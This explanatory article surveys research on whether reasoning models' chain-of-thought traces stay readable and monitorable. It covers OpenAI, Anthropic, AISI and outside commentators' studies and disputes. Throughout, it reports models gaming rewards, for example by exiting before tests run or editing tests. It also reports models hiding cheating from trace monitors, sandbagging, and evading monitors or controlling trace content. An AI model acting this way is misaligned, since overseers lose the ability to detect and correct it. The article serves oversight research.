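The verifier first learns to predict whether a solution is right. The strong model, called the prover, then trains in two roles. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns reward for wrong solutions that do. Both kinds of solution go into the verifier's training data, and the cycle repeats. Without the sneaky role, the prover could learn to be persuasive instead of clear, because the verifier would never train on deliberately misleading arguments.

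As training progressed, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only models had served as checkers in training. They also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions. When models were trained for correct answers alone, people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging solutions from a heavily optimised model as from a less optimised one. This is direct evidence that outcome rewards can make reasoning harder for people to follow.

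The model trained to satisfy the verifier gained about half as much accuracy as one trained only for correct answers, a loss called the "legibility tax."

That estimate comes from models in the GPT-4 family, which wrote short solutions to easy problems. With a current reasoning model, a developer could apply a verifier to the answer alone. The weaker models' trouble with GPT-OSS-120B's traces shows that the problem the method addressed persists.

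### Showing users a summary

A developer can also leave the trace unchanged and give users a readable account of it. For the cold-start data, DeepSeek had another model turn R1-Zero's traces into full solutions. The instructions in *DeepSeek-R1* were for that model to show the key steps, stay faithful to the trace and add no new reasoning. Magistral's instructions call for the model itself to write a summary that contains every critical step.

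Using a separate model to summarize the trace cannot affect the reasoning model's accuracy, because the reasoning model's weights and trace stay the same. The user gets a readable summary in the right language, and the developer keeps the raw trace for monitoring.

However, a summary can't repair a trace that nobody understands. The summarising model has to omit a line such as o3's "overshadow parted illusions" or guess what it means, and readers are less likely to notice a fluent guess than the original gibberish. Anyone who needs to know why the reasoning model acted as it did still has to read the raw trace.

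### Why rewarding acceptable traces can backfire

If a reward depends on the content of a trace, a model that cheats can increase its reward either by no longer cheating or by continuing to cheat without mentioning it in the trace.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit before the tests had run. GPT-4o, as a monitor, caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the traces and 60% when it saw only the model's actions. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With a little of this training, the model cheated less and solved more tasks. With too much, it went back to cheating often but no longer revealed its intentions in the trace.

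This example shows how one reward can do both. Suppose honest attempts pass the tests 40% of the time and cheating attempts pass 90% of the time. A pass earns 1 point, and the model loses 1 point if the monitor catches it cheating. The monitor catches open cheating 95% of the time and unmentioned cheating 10% of the time.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.40 |
| Cheats and mentions it in the trace | 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05 |
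| Cheats without mentioning it | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |

At first, nearly all the cheating is open, so honest attempts earn more reward and cheating becomes rarer. Once a few attempts cheat without mentioning it, they earn twice as much reward as honest ones, and further training makes them common. The resulting traces may be in clear English, so a readability score would not detect the problem.

In a January 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, advised developers, all else equal, to "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'" and to avoid training traces for any purpose other than improving outputs and actions. Like Korbak and colleagues, it declined to recommend publishing raw traces. The Forum allows for exceptions because future research may show that process supervision is worth the loss of monitorability.

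The Forum recommends measuring monitorability and using the scores to choose between algorithms, datasets and model designs. For example, a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its traces much less legible. Choosing methods this way puts far less pressure on the wording of traces than a reward does, because training doesn't reward individual traces for looking clear. Repeating such choices many times would still favour methods whose traces only look good.

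### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers can reward traces without meaning to. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, the language models that scored attempts for the reward had been able to see the traces. OpenAI found the problem by running a new system for detecting such mistakes on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, written after OpenAI shared a draft of its report, puts the share of affected attempts at 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also reports that a similar mistake at Anthropic exposed traces in 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

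OpenAI looked for damage in several ways:

- Letting graders see the trace had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave.
- The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.
- OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, and its monitorability score did not change. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- OpenAI also ran experiments that put deliberate pressure on traces. Most of them affected more samples than the accidents had, and the properties it tracked did not change substantially.

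Redwood Research mostly agrees that the accident probably did little harm. Its reviewer estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. For example, two graders that can't see the trace might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly, so the comparison could miss an effect of 1%.

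As an example of such an effect, the reviewer supposes that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and that the grader penalized only those. The model could then learn to stop mentioning the goals without any other change in its traces, so its monitorability score would stay the same. This would involve only 15 in a million of all attempts (0.1% of 1.5%), though the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. But the whole run may have produced around ten trillion tokens, so even a tiny share of it could amount to more training than most published experiments on the subject. The reviewer puts the chance that the accident suppressed evidence of this kind at about 3%.

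This would matter most for judging whether a model has bad goals. If the model tried to do something harmful, its trace would probably still show the attempt, because planning the harm would require reasoning. But Redwood Research warns that the developer could miss early evidence of misalignment, and later models trained on this model's outputs could inherit the problem.

The conclusions also depend on trusting OpenAI, which did not publish the evidence for some of its claims. The reviewer finds the report very reasonable assuming the best about the missing information, but not at all convincing assuming OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure readers. In response to criticism, OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication.

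The review reports no measurements of the effect on Anthropic's models, so it can't show whether the accident helped keep their traces close to ordinary English.

### Which remedies avoid the objection

Cold-start data largely avoids the problem, because it shapes the model's writing before reinforcement learning starts and no reward depends on the trace. A commenter on Redwood Research's review suggests that imitating tidy traces could still teach a model that its reasoning ought to look nice, but guesses that this matters little if the imitation comes first. But the effect of cold-start data can wear off during reinforcement learning, as it did at DeepSeek.

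Filtering samples for a new round of imitation training is riskier because it selects traces by their appearance. DeepSeek filtered by language and layout, so a trace that openly described cheating in tidy English would have passed. A filter that also removed worrying statements would train the next model to leave them out.

The language-consistency reward acts directly on the trace, which goes against the Frontier Model Forum's advice. But it depends only on the trace's language. A model that writes "I'll skip the tests" in English receives the full reward, so the reward gives it no incentive to hide the plan. The more likely failure is odd wording in the right language, like the request for permission in Jinnai's model.

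The objection applies fully to rewards that depend on the content of the trace. DeepSeek's safety reward is one example, since a trace that describes a harmful plan can lose reward even if the final answer is harmless. Zhang and colleagues' overlap score is another, since a model could earn it by listing the expected intermediate results without using them to reach its answer. The objection also applies to prover-verifier training if a developer uses it on traces. Training with the sneaky prover exposes the verifier to misleading arguments, but in the 2024 experiment these were only wrong solutions to arithmetic problems, not attempts to hide a motive.

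A summary written by a separate model avoids the objection completely if the summary has no effect on the reasoning model's reward. DeepSeek's approach, in which R1 writes its own summary and is rewarded for a helpful one, carries some risk of feedback spillover. Redwood Research thinks that spillover and training on the outputs of earlier models may well affect monitorability more than the accidental grading did, and that focusing too much on preventing direct training on traces would be a mistake.

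## Readability across longer training and newer models

If traces become less readable the longer a model trains, remedies such as cold-start data and language rewards will have to become stronger. Researchers could test directly whether this happens by scoring the readability of traces at many points in one long training run, then doing the same for the next model. Developers of frontier models have mostly tracked monitorability instead.

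Monitorability can fall for at least three reasons, and only one of them is a loss of readability. Suppose a model has to repair a program and decides to edit the tests so that they pass. Its trace could become harder to read, with a line like "vantage tests, parted fix" in place of a clear statement of the plan. The trace could get shorter, because the model can now work out the edit without writing anything down. Or the model could gain more control over what it writes, and produce a long, clear trace about the bug that leaves out the plan to edit the tests. The short trace and the selective one could both get full marks on Google DeepMind's legibility scale.

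### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025; details in Guan et al.) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. A monitor's score is its true positive rate (the share of positive cases it flags) times its true negative rate (the share of negative cases it clears). A monitor that flags 90% of cheating attempts and clears 95% of honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

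Guan and colleagues chose this product because the rate of misbehavior changes during training, and many common scores depend on that rate. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of cheating attempts and clears 99% of honest ones. F1, which combines the share of cheating caught with the share of flags that are correct, is 0.99 if half the attempts involve cheating but only about 0.66 if 1 in 100 do. A model that began cheating less often would therefore seem harder to monitor. The product of the two 99% rates is 0.98 in both cases.

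The researchers also need to know whether the property the monitor looks for was present. Sometimes they set an impossible coding task, so a model whose program passes the tests must have cheated. Sometimes they use problems with few known solutions. For one problem, which asks for the speed of a muon (a short-lived particle), experts listed the theorems that lead to the answer. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should find one of those theorems in the trace.

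In other tests, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor notices the effect of the change. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with a hint that favours D. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the D answers. A monitor that flags at least 71% of them gets a true positive rate of 1, and one that flags 35% gets about 0.5. This scoring is lenient because the hint may have caused more than 71% of the D answers. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, the hint caused 94% of them, so a monitor could miss about a quarter of those and still get a rate of 1.

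None of these tests grades the wording of a trace. Guan and colleagues argue that the tests still account for odd wording, because the score should fall if strange text hides something the monitor needs. In one failed example, the model seems to use the Chinese remainder theorem, but the text is confusing and never names it. However, the score wouldn't fall if a trace full of odd words still contained one plain sentence about cheating. The usual monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, is also an OpenAI model and may follow the company's strange traces better than a person would. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that habits shared among OpenAI's models may have inflated those models' scores.

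To check that the score could detect a decline, the researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini to write uninformative traces. Its score dropped sharply, mostly because the traces became much shorter. Partway through training, the length stabilised, but the score kept falling as the traces came to consist of single filler words such as "Weasel". The score therefore falls both when traces get shorter and when they become meaningless, and a separate token count is needed to tell which caused a drop.

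### Scores over one training run

Guan and colleagues scored the monitorability of early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max at successive points in their reinforcement learning. In both runs the average score rose considerably at the start and then mostly levelled off, though it fell noticeably in the middle of the Codex Max run. The score largely rose and fell with the number of tokens in the traces. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at its current scale doesn't materially reduce monitorability, but noted that it had studied only two runs and that much larger ones might behave differently.

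o3's scores fell on three of the more artificial tests, though the averages don't show this. Two of these tests used questions with hints, and scores probably fell because the model had started to write less on them. The third tested whether the model underperformed on purpose. That behaviour nearly vanished during training, so the score was mostly noise. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later released a filter that makes such estimates less sensitive to noise.

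The early rise also appears in much smaller models, but it depends on the training data. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) applied GRPO to Qwen3-4B and to a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with rewards only for accuracy and format. They trained separate copies on mathematics, code, science, instruction following (meeting explicit requirements in the prompt) and mixtures of these. Most of their tests added hints to questions. The table shows how much the score changed, averaged over both models on science, code and general knowledge tests.

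| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column uses the best score within the first 300 steps. The best of several noisy scores is usually a little too high, so the early gains are probably somewhat smaller than they look. The pattern still resembles OpenAI's, with a quick rise followed by little change or a slight decline.

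Getting better at the tasks didn't reliably make the models easier to monitor, and on some tests performance and monitorability moved in opposite directions. Training on instruction-following data did help, even when it came late. After 600 steps on the other data, another 600 on instruction following raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 for the Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the distilled one.

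Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. The models did not come to rely more on their traces when they answered. A model that attends more to its prompt is probably more likely to mention a hint in it, which is what the monitor looks for, so part of the gain may be specific to tests with hints. Both models had learned to write long reasoning before this training, which lasted only 800 steps, so the study can't show what happens to a base model or over a much longer run.

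Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), compares training with and without pressure on the trace. In a small run with training on the trace, the share of reward hacks (ways of earning reward without doing the task properly) that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that outcome rewards alone did not make the traces less likely to mention hacking, at least in a small run.

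### Longer traces and larger models

Models that write longer reasoning traces are generally easier to monitor. OpenAI varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers, and found that monitorability scores rose with trace length. Monitors given the trace did far better than monitors given only the model's actions and answers.

Pretraining a larger model may make its reasoning harder to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To measure the effect, OpenAI trained models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. At equal ability, a small model that reasoned at length was usually easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly.

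A developer could therefore deploy the smaller model at higher effort. OpenAI calls the added computation and slight loss of capability a monitorability tax. The estimate is rough because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend.

Follow-up questions can also supplement short traces. When researchers asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the new reasoning, its scores improved, especially for models that had reasoned briefly the first time. The scores improved less when the monitor saw only the models' answers, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user.

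Training may also be able to reverse some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) took three models whose traces had become less informative, through causes such as compression, and trained them to increase the mutual information between trace and output. This measures how much knowing the trace narrows down what the model will do. The training recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. But mutual information would stay the same if every word were replaced by a private symbol, so this objective doesn't by itself favour plain English.

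### The fall with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and disclosed that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its trace and better able to control what it writes there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing "a substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models.

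The card also reports that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's for most output lengths, even for a monitor that could read everything. Astra writes fewer reasoning tokens, which gives a monitor less evidence, but its traces must also reveal less at a given length, because otherwise the two models should score about the same at equal length.

The decline was uneven across tests. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 commentary on the system card, reports that Astra stayed close to Sol or to a perfect score on some of them. It finds that the declines were concentrated in tests where a model might have a reason not to reveal its reasoning, such as tests of destructive actions. This is one reader's interpretation of a chart, and the commentary notes that tasks also differ in how much written reasoning they require.

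OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning (steganography). When a task needed written reasoning, Astra did not seem able to disguise it. This finding is more relevant to readability than the other results, but it doesn't rule out odd vocabulary or clipped notes, which a reader would notice.

The largest measured change was in models' control over their traces. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that frontier models had little ability to follow instructions about the content of their traces. OpenAI considered this reassuring, because a model that can't shape its trace on request probably can't shape it to mislead a monitor either. By September the situation had changed. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, gives these success rates for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

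| Model | Traces the model controlled as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

More control doesn't make a trace harder to read, and could make it easier to read if a developer asked for plain language and the model complied. However, Astra's control seems to work better in one direction. When OpenAI prompted it to be more monitorable, its monitorability did not improve.

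Control over reasoning traces has risen across OpenAI's models, but the trend differs between companies, so a new frontier model doesn't always have more control than the last. Earlier Claude models had much more control than OpenAI's, possibly because of Anthropic's accidental grading, and Claude Mythos Preview scored higher on one version of the test than the later Mythos 5.1. Cheng reports that Google's models, including weaker ones, also have more control than OpenAI's. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out before the standard test existed, so nobody knew at the time how high it would score.

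### The dispute over recurrent depth

Two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains the worry this raises about "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning that stays inside the network and never appears as text.

An ordinary model runs the text through its layers once for each token it writes. A model with recurrent depth can repeat some of those layers before it writes the next token. For example, a model with 60 layers that runs its middle 20 three times does 100 layers of computation in sequence without any added weights. A model has to write down intermediate results when a problem needs more steps than it can do for one token, as in the rotation puzzle. Extra depth lets it do more steps per token, so it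 can solve harder problems without writing anything down.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim takes this to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. His reply changed the minds of some researchers whom the report had alarmed, though others worried that OpenAI or a competitor would later use the technique much more.

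OpenAI says the architecture had little to do with the fall in monitorability. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at the company, attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture or direct pressure on the trace. As evidence, Korbak said that control had increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and that across a few generations control was strongly correlated with what models could do without a trace.

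*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes the explanation. The fall was larger than the trend in earlier models would predict, and control increased in Astra, whereas the March study found that reinforcement learning reduced it. Possible additional causes include recurrent depth, accidental pressure on the trace, and pretraining text that now contains many accounts of companies monitoring their models, but the commentary doesn't test any of these.

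The correlation that Korbak describes can't show which account is right, because recurrent depth would also help a model work without a trace. In November 2026, OpenAI published a broader study that supports part of each account. It used two indirect measures: how well models solve problems without a trace and how well they control the trace's content. Lower perplexity in the base model (better prediction of text) and some changes to the architecture improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale.

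draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draws the same link between perplexity and reasoning without a trace, and adds that looped architectures can strengthen the effect. The post asks all frontier companies to publish both figures for their models, as OpenAI has. If the link holds, monitorability can fall because of better pretraining, even if a developer never changes its reinforcement learning.

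Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on traces than before:

- Models now reason while they talk to people, use tools and work with other AIs. Developers have to supervise much of that activity, so it is harder to keep supervision away from the reasoning.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

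None of these is a claim that the text itself has become harder to read.

### Problems solved without written working

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the same abilities from outside the companies, in pre-release tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, Taylor and colleagues say that some weakened faster than they had expected.

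One test asks models to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. AISI rates each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model reached about 6 minutes.

The size of that jump is uncertain. When Astra came out, AISI estimated around 30 minutes but cautioned that this might be too high because some test problems could have been in Astra's training data. AISI also had little time for that round of testing. OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra that answers without reasoning, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

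A 40-minute mathematics problem is also an imperfect guide to other tasks. A model might do algebra without writing out the steps and still need written notes to keep track of a long software project. Still, the result suggests that for many short tasks, a monitor may learn little from a readable trace, because the model could have done the work without writing one.

AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over traces tens of thousands of words long. These tests used explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. AISI and OpenAI both found that recent models got past some monitors more often than earlier ones did when told to avoid detection.

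AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) bases monitorability on a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, so a decline in monitorability may be unrelated to the wording of the trace.

### What each study measured

| Study | Text harder to read | Less text | More control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Only if it misleads the monitor | Length of traces | Not measured |
| Xiong and colleagues | Only if it misleads the monitor | Effect of length limits in training | Not measured |
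| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Search for hidden meanings | Scores at different lengths | Measured |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Not measured | Problems solved without a trace | Measured |
| AISI | Not measured | Problems solved without a trace | Measured |
| Apollo Research on o3 | Frequency of odd words | Not measured | Not measured |

There is little direct evidence on readability during training. The main evidence is that odd words increased in o3, language mixing increased in a few small models, and Sullivan and Koller found that outcome rewards made the traces of two small models harder for other models to follow. None of the frontier studies used the same judge to grade the readability of successive versions of a model.

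o3 is the one frontier model with published measurements of both wording and monitorability over its training. Its odd vocabulary grew sharply during capability training, but its average monitorability rose and then held steady. The two teams may not have looked at the same stretch of training, and OpenAI's monitor may have been unusually good at reading o3. Even so, the comparison suggests that a model's wording can drift a long way without making its behaviour much harder to predict.

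Readable reasoning can also be less monitorable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes in ordinary English, but it had the lowest monitorability of the models, including o3, that Guan and colleagues compared on tasks without tools.

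## Expert views on whether readability will keep falling

Few studies have measured readability directly during training, so most predictions about it rest on judgement. Bronson Schoen, nostalgebraist and 1a3orn, who have argued about it longest, all think o3's repeated strings of words serve no useful purpose, and none of them thinks a strong model has to write strangely. Schoen expects a disciplined developer could keep traces plain without losing much performance. The three disagree about what happens when a developer rewards right answers and does nothing about the wording.

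### The case that drift is the default

According to Korbak and colleagues, nearly all the pressure on a model's wording before reasoning models came from text that people had written or judged, because developers followed pretraining with reinforcement learning based on human ratings. Outcome rewards lack this human influence, so the paper warns that training may stop rewarding readable text, especially if developers spend far more computing power on outcome-based training. As a precedent, it cites the picture-game experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues.

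The paper also describes a counteracting force, a strong "natural language prior" that models acquire in pretraining and that keeps traces understandable by default. The forecast therefore depends on whether outcome training overcomes this prior, and the paper doesn't estimate how much training that would take. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) listed drift from legible English as one of four threats, alongside direct pressure on traces, indirect pressure, and models that reason without writing.

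Schoen offers evidence that wording can change more over longer training. Meta's technical report on an open coding model found that gibberish usually lowers reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. Later it can become more common, because some attempts that contain it succeed and training reinforces them, especially on long software tasks. If this is typical, a short experiment would show gibberish becoming rarer but miss its later increase. Nostalgebraist accepts that the Meta result is some evidence that reinforcement learning can reinforce gibberish, but doesn't think it explains why some companies' models are so much easier to read than others'.

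The main evidence of drift comes from o3, whose reasoning traces contained more and more odd words during capability training, before any safety training was applied to them. Schoen thinks people who expect outcome-based training to leave word meanings unchanged have no evidence for it, and points out that the language in people's private notes also drifts, as do the languages of isolated communities.

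A later OpenAI model, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, is another example. For its system card, Apollo Research found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more common where the reasoning had broken down into loops. Schoen argues that if researchers blame each strange model on its own training accident, they can explain any result afterwards but could not have predicted this one.

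Arun Jose, who posts as Jozdien, conceded that a faulty host had contaminated the DeepSeek-R1 results but still thinks Schoen's claims hold up. According to Schoen, Jose's paper also found that paraphrasing the unreadable passages sometimes restored accuracy. That fits Schoen's position, which is that odd wording appears by default, not that models need it.

Those who think drift is the default say that many models still write readable traces because developers have put pressure on those traces, perhaps without noticing. Korbak and colleagues describe two indirect ways this can happen. If people who rate answers can also see the trace, a readable trace may earn the answer a better rating, and a reward model trained on those ratings will pass on the preference even if it never sees a trace. Developers may also read traces to find cheating and then repair the tests that allowed it. Over several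 training runs, this favours models whose cheating doesn't show in the trace, but it has no obvious effect on grammar or vocabulary.

### The case that o3 is an exception

Nostalgebraist says that there is little evidence about what makes traces more or less readable, and that at present a model's performance doesn't depend much on its style. On this view, the wording can go various ways, depending on messy details such as the starting model. This is a weaker claim than the one Schoen has sometimes attributed to nostalgebraist, that models write clear English by default.

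Nostalgebraist's best evidence is a list of nine model families that write much closer to ordinary English than o3. Some of the models on it are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. On one chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 writes in full sentences about whether it has misread the name of a compound, while o3 mixes lines of recognisable chemistry with "But vantage illusions parted". If o3's style were the default, nostalgebraist would expect some other company to have ended up with it by using a simple recipe without caring much about readability. DeepSeek came close to that approach with R1-Zero, whose traces nostalgebraist recalls as much more readable than o3's.

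Schoen replies that DeepSeek complained about R1-Zero's readability and added cold-start data and other measures to fix it. This rebuts the claim that outcome training leaves traces perfectly readable, but it doesn't show how large the effect was. R1-Zero could easily have been less readable than R1 and still much more readable than o3.

1a3orn objects to counting each OpenAI model as separate evidence of strange traces. Companies often train a new model on traces from the previous one during midtraining, a supervised stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If OpenAI did this with o3's traces, the GPT-5 models would have inherited o3's habits, and the whole series would count as one observation. 1a3orn knew of only one other independent source of evidence for truly strange traces, Jose's paper. After looking at hundreds of traces from Ling, MiniMax, DeepSeek and other models,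 1a3orn had not found unintelligible text that seemed to arise naturally.

OpenAI has not confirmed that it trained the GPT-5 models on o3's traces. Another commenter asked why OpenAI wouldn't have filtered out the strange traces, and suggested that nearly all of them may have contained some oddity. Training on o3's traces also can't easily explain why GPT-5.3-Codex used non-Latin scripts more than thirty times as often as the earlier models Apollo had measured. Something in its own training, or in a new base model, must have changed.

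Nostalgebraist thinks the explanation may lie in OpenAI's general approach, because its models also pick up verbal reflexes in the text that users see. For example, one chat version of GPT-5.2 often announced its tone in a heading, such as wanting to say something gently but firmly. New quirks in a new OpenAI model fit this pattern, though nostalgebraist admits making this point only after the fact. Nostalgebraist also predicts that the gap in readability between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's will not close.

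1a3orn predicts that OpenAI will eventually drop the strange style of its models' reasoning traces. As long as the style is less efficient than English, companies lose money on it, and a well-designed reinforcement learning run should train it away. This argument applies to wording that makes a model worse, but not to wording that makes no difference. 1a3orn thinks such neutral drift is also unlikely, partly because of how pretraining works, but acknowledges not having argued for this.

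The two sides are also partly discussing different things. 1a3orn says that o3's new jargon falls short of the private languages bored nine-year-olds invent in five minutes. Schoen replies that the claim is only that familiar words change their meanings, not that there is a new language. Such changes are hard to notice, as with "scoreboard" in o3, so someone who reads a few dozen Kimi traces and finds them fluent could easily miss them. Neither side cites a word-by-word study of Gemini, Grok or Kimi.

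### Why Claude's traces read as ordinary English

Claude should be a good test of whether outcome training always makes traces harder to read once developers stop rewarding the traces directly. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic said that it had rewarded traces directly in earlier models but stopped with the Claude 4.5 generation, yet nostalgebraist saw no decline in readability in the newer models. Those models still learned to imitate traces from older ones before their reinforcement learning began, and this readable starting point seems to have kept their own traces readable.

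Schoen had long suspected that training still put some pressure on Claude's traces. Nearly every developer penalises length in some way, which ought to produce at least mild clipping, such as "linter complaining" for "the linter is complaining", but Claude's traces seemed to lack even that. Anthropic then disclosed that graders had accidentally seen some traces, which made the later models a much poorer test of whether traces stay readable without such pressure. Schoen took the disclosure as a strong reason to think that pressure, rather than a good starting point, explained Claude's readability. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had disagreed with Schoen about Claude, appears to have changed position. On this view, there may never have been a Claude model free of pressure on its traces, since each one either had its own traces graded or learned from a model that did.

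Nostalgebraist doubts that the accident was strong enough to explain Claude's prose. The graders saw traces in only a small share of episodes and had no instructions about what to do with them. Schoen had been surprised that o3's safety training made its text more repetitive. Nostalgebraist argues that if experts can't predict which way a deliberate intervention will change a model's text, they shouldn't be confident about the effect of an accidental one.

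Schoen replies that these are different kinds of pressure, because o3 imitated examples while Claude received rewards that could depend on the trace. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show how much the rewards shaped Claude's wording, and nobody has published a version of Claude trained without the leak. Given the disclosure, Claude's readable traces are weak evidence for either side.

### How much a readable model should count

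Nostalgebraist objects that Schoen's view may be impossible to refute. Schoen counts unreadable traces as evidence of default drift, but when a model's traces are readable, Schoen says the developer may have intervened to keep them that way, which outsiders can't check. R1 has been cited in both ways, first as an unreadable model and later as a readable one whose developer had taken countermeasures. Schoen, in turn, says that Nostalgebraist and 1a3orn attribute every unreadable model to poor training technique, and asks what evidence would change their minds.

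Both complaints depend on one unknown number, the share of developers who put pressure on traces. Suppose that under the first theory, default drift, traces always become hard to read unless the developer puts pressure on them, and pressure always keeps them readable. Under the second theory, one model family in ten becomes hard to read, whatever the developer does. If half of all developers apply pressure, a given family has a 50% chance of being readable under the first theory and a 90% chance under the second. Each readable family then multiplies the odds in favour of default drift by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each unreadable one multiplies them by 0.5/0.1, or 5. The table applies this to nostalgebraist's nine readable families and to o3.

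| Developers who press on traces | Nine readable families | o3 | Combined effect on the odds of default drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Divide by about 19,700 | Multiply by 7 | Divide by about 2,800 |
| 50% | Divide by about 200 | Multiply by 5 | Divide by about 40 |
| 80% | Divide by about 2.9 | Multiply by 2 | Divide by about 1.4 |

The readable models nearly refute default drift if developers rarely put pressure on traces, but they hardly matter if such pressure is common, in which case Schoen is right to give them little weight. The calculation overstates the evidence from the nine families, which are not independent because companies copy each other's recipes and train on each other's outputs. It also tests a cruder theory than Schoen's, which predicts changes in meaning and not wholly unreadable text. Still, the calculation shows why the argument stalled. Only the developers know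 how often they put pressure on traces, and some of them have done so without realising it.

### Learning drifted text like a dialect

If traces do drift, readers might be able to learn the new usage. Schoen compares o3's earlier traces to one person's private shorthand and would like someone to train a model to translate such text back into ordinary English. The idea is most promising for words with fairly steady meanings, such as "watchers" or "craft", and least promising for "overshadow".

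Models are poor at explaining their own reasoning text. According to 凤凰网科技's account of Schoen's podcast interview, a model asked in a chat why it kept writing "illusions" will sincerely deny having used the word. Nostalgebraist gave o3 a string of words it often uses, beginning "marinade parted illusions", and asked it to think until it had worked out what they meant. o3 treated the string as a puzzle, counting letters, trying synonyms and shifting the alphabet. It then began repeating the same words over and over, without connecting its own behaviour to the question.

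Nostalgebraist takes the models' failure to explain their own strange words as a hint that the words carry little meaning, but admits that the evidence is hard to summarise precisely. Schoen thinks the failure has no bearing on whether the words help the model reason, because OpenAI's models treat private reasoning and conversation with the user as separate channels. A person might likewise fail to explain a habit they rely on. But in nostalgebraist's experiment, the strange words appeared in the reasoning channel, alongside the attempt to interpret them, so the separation can't be the whole explanation.

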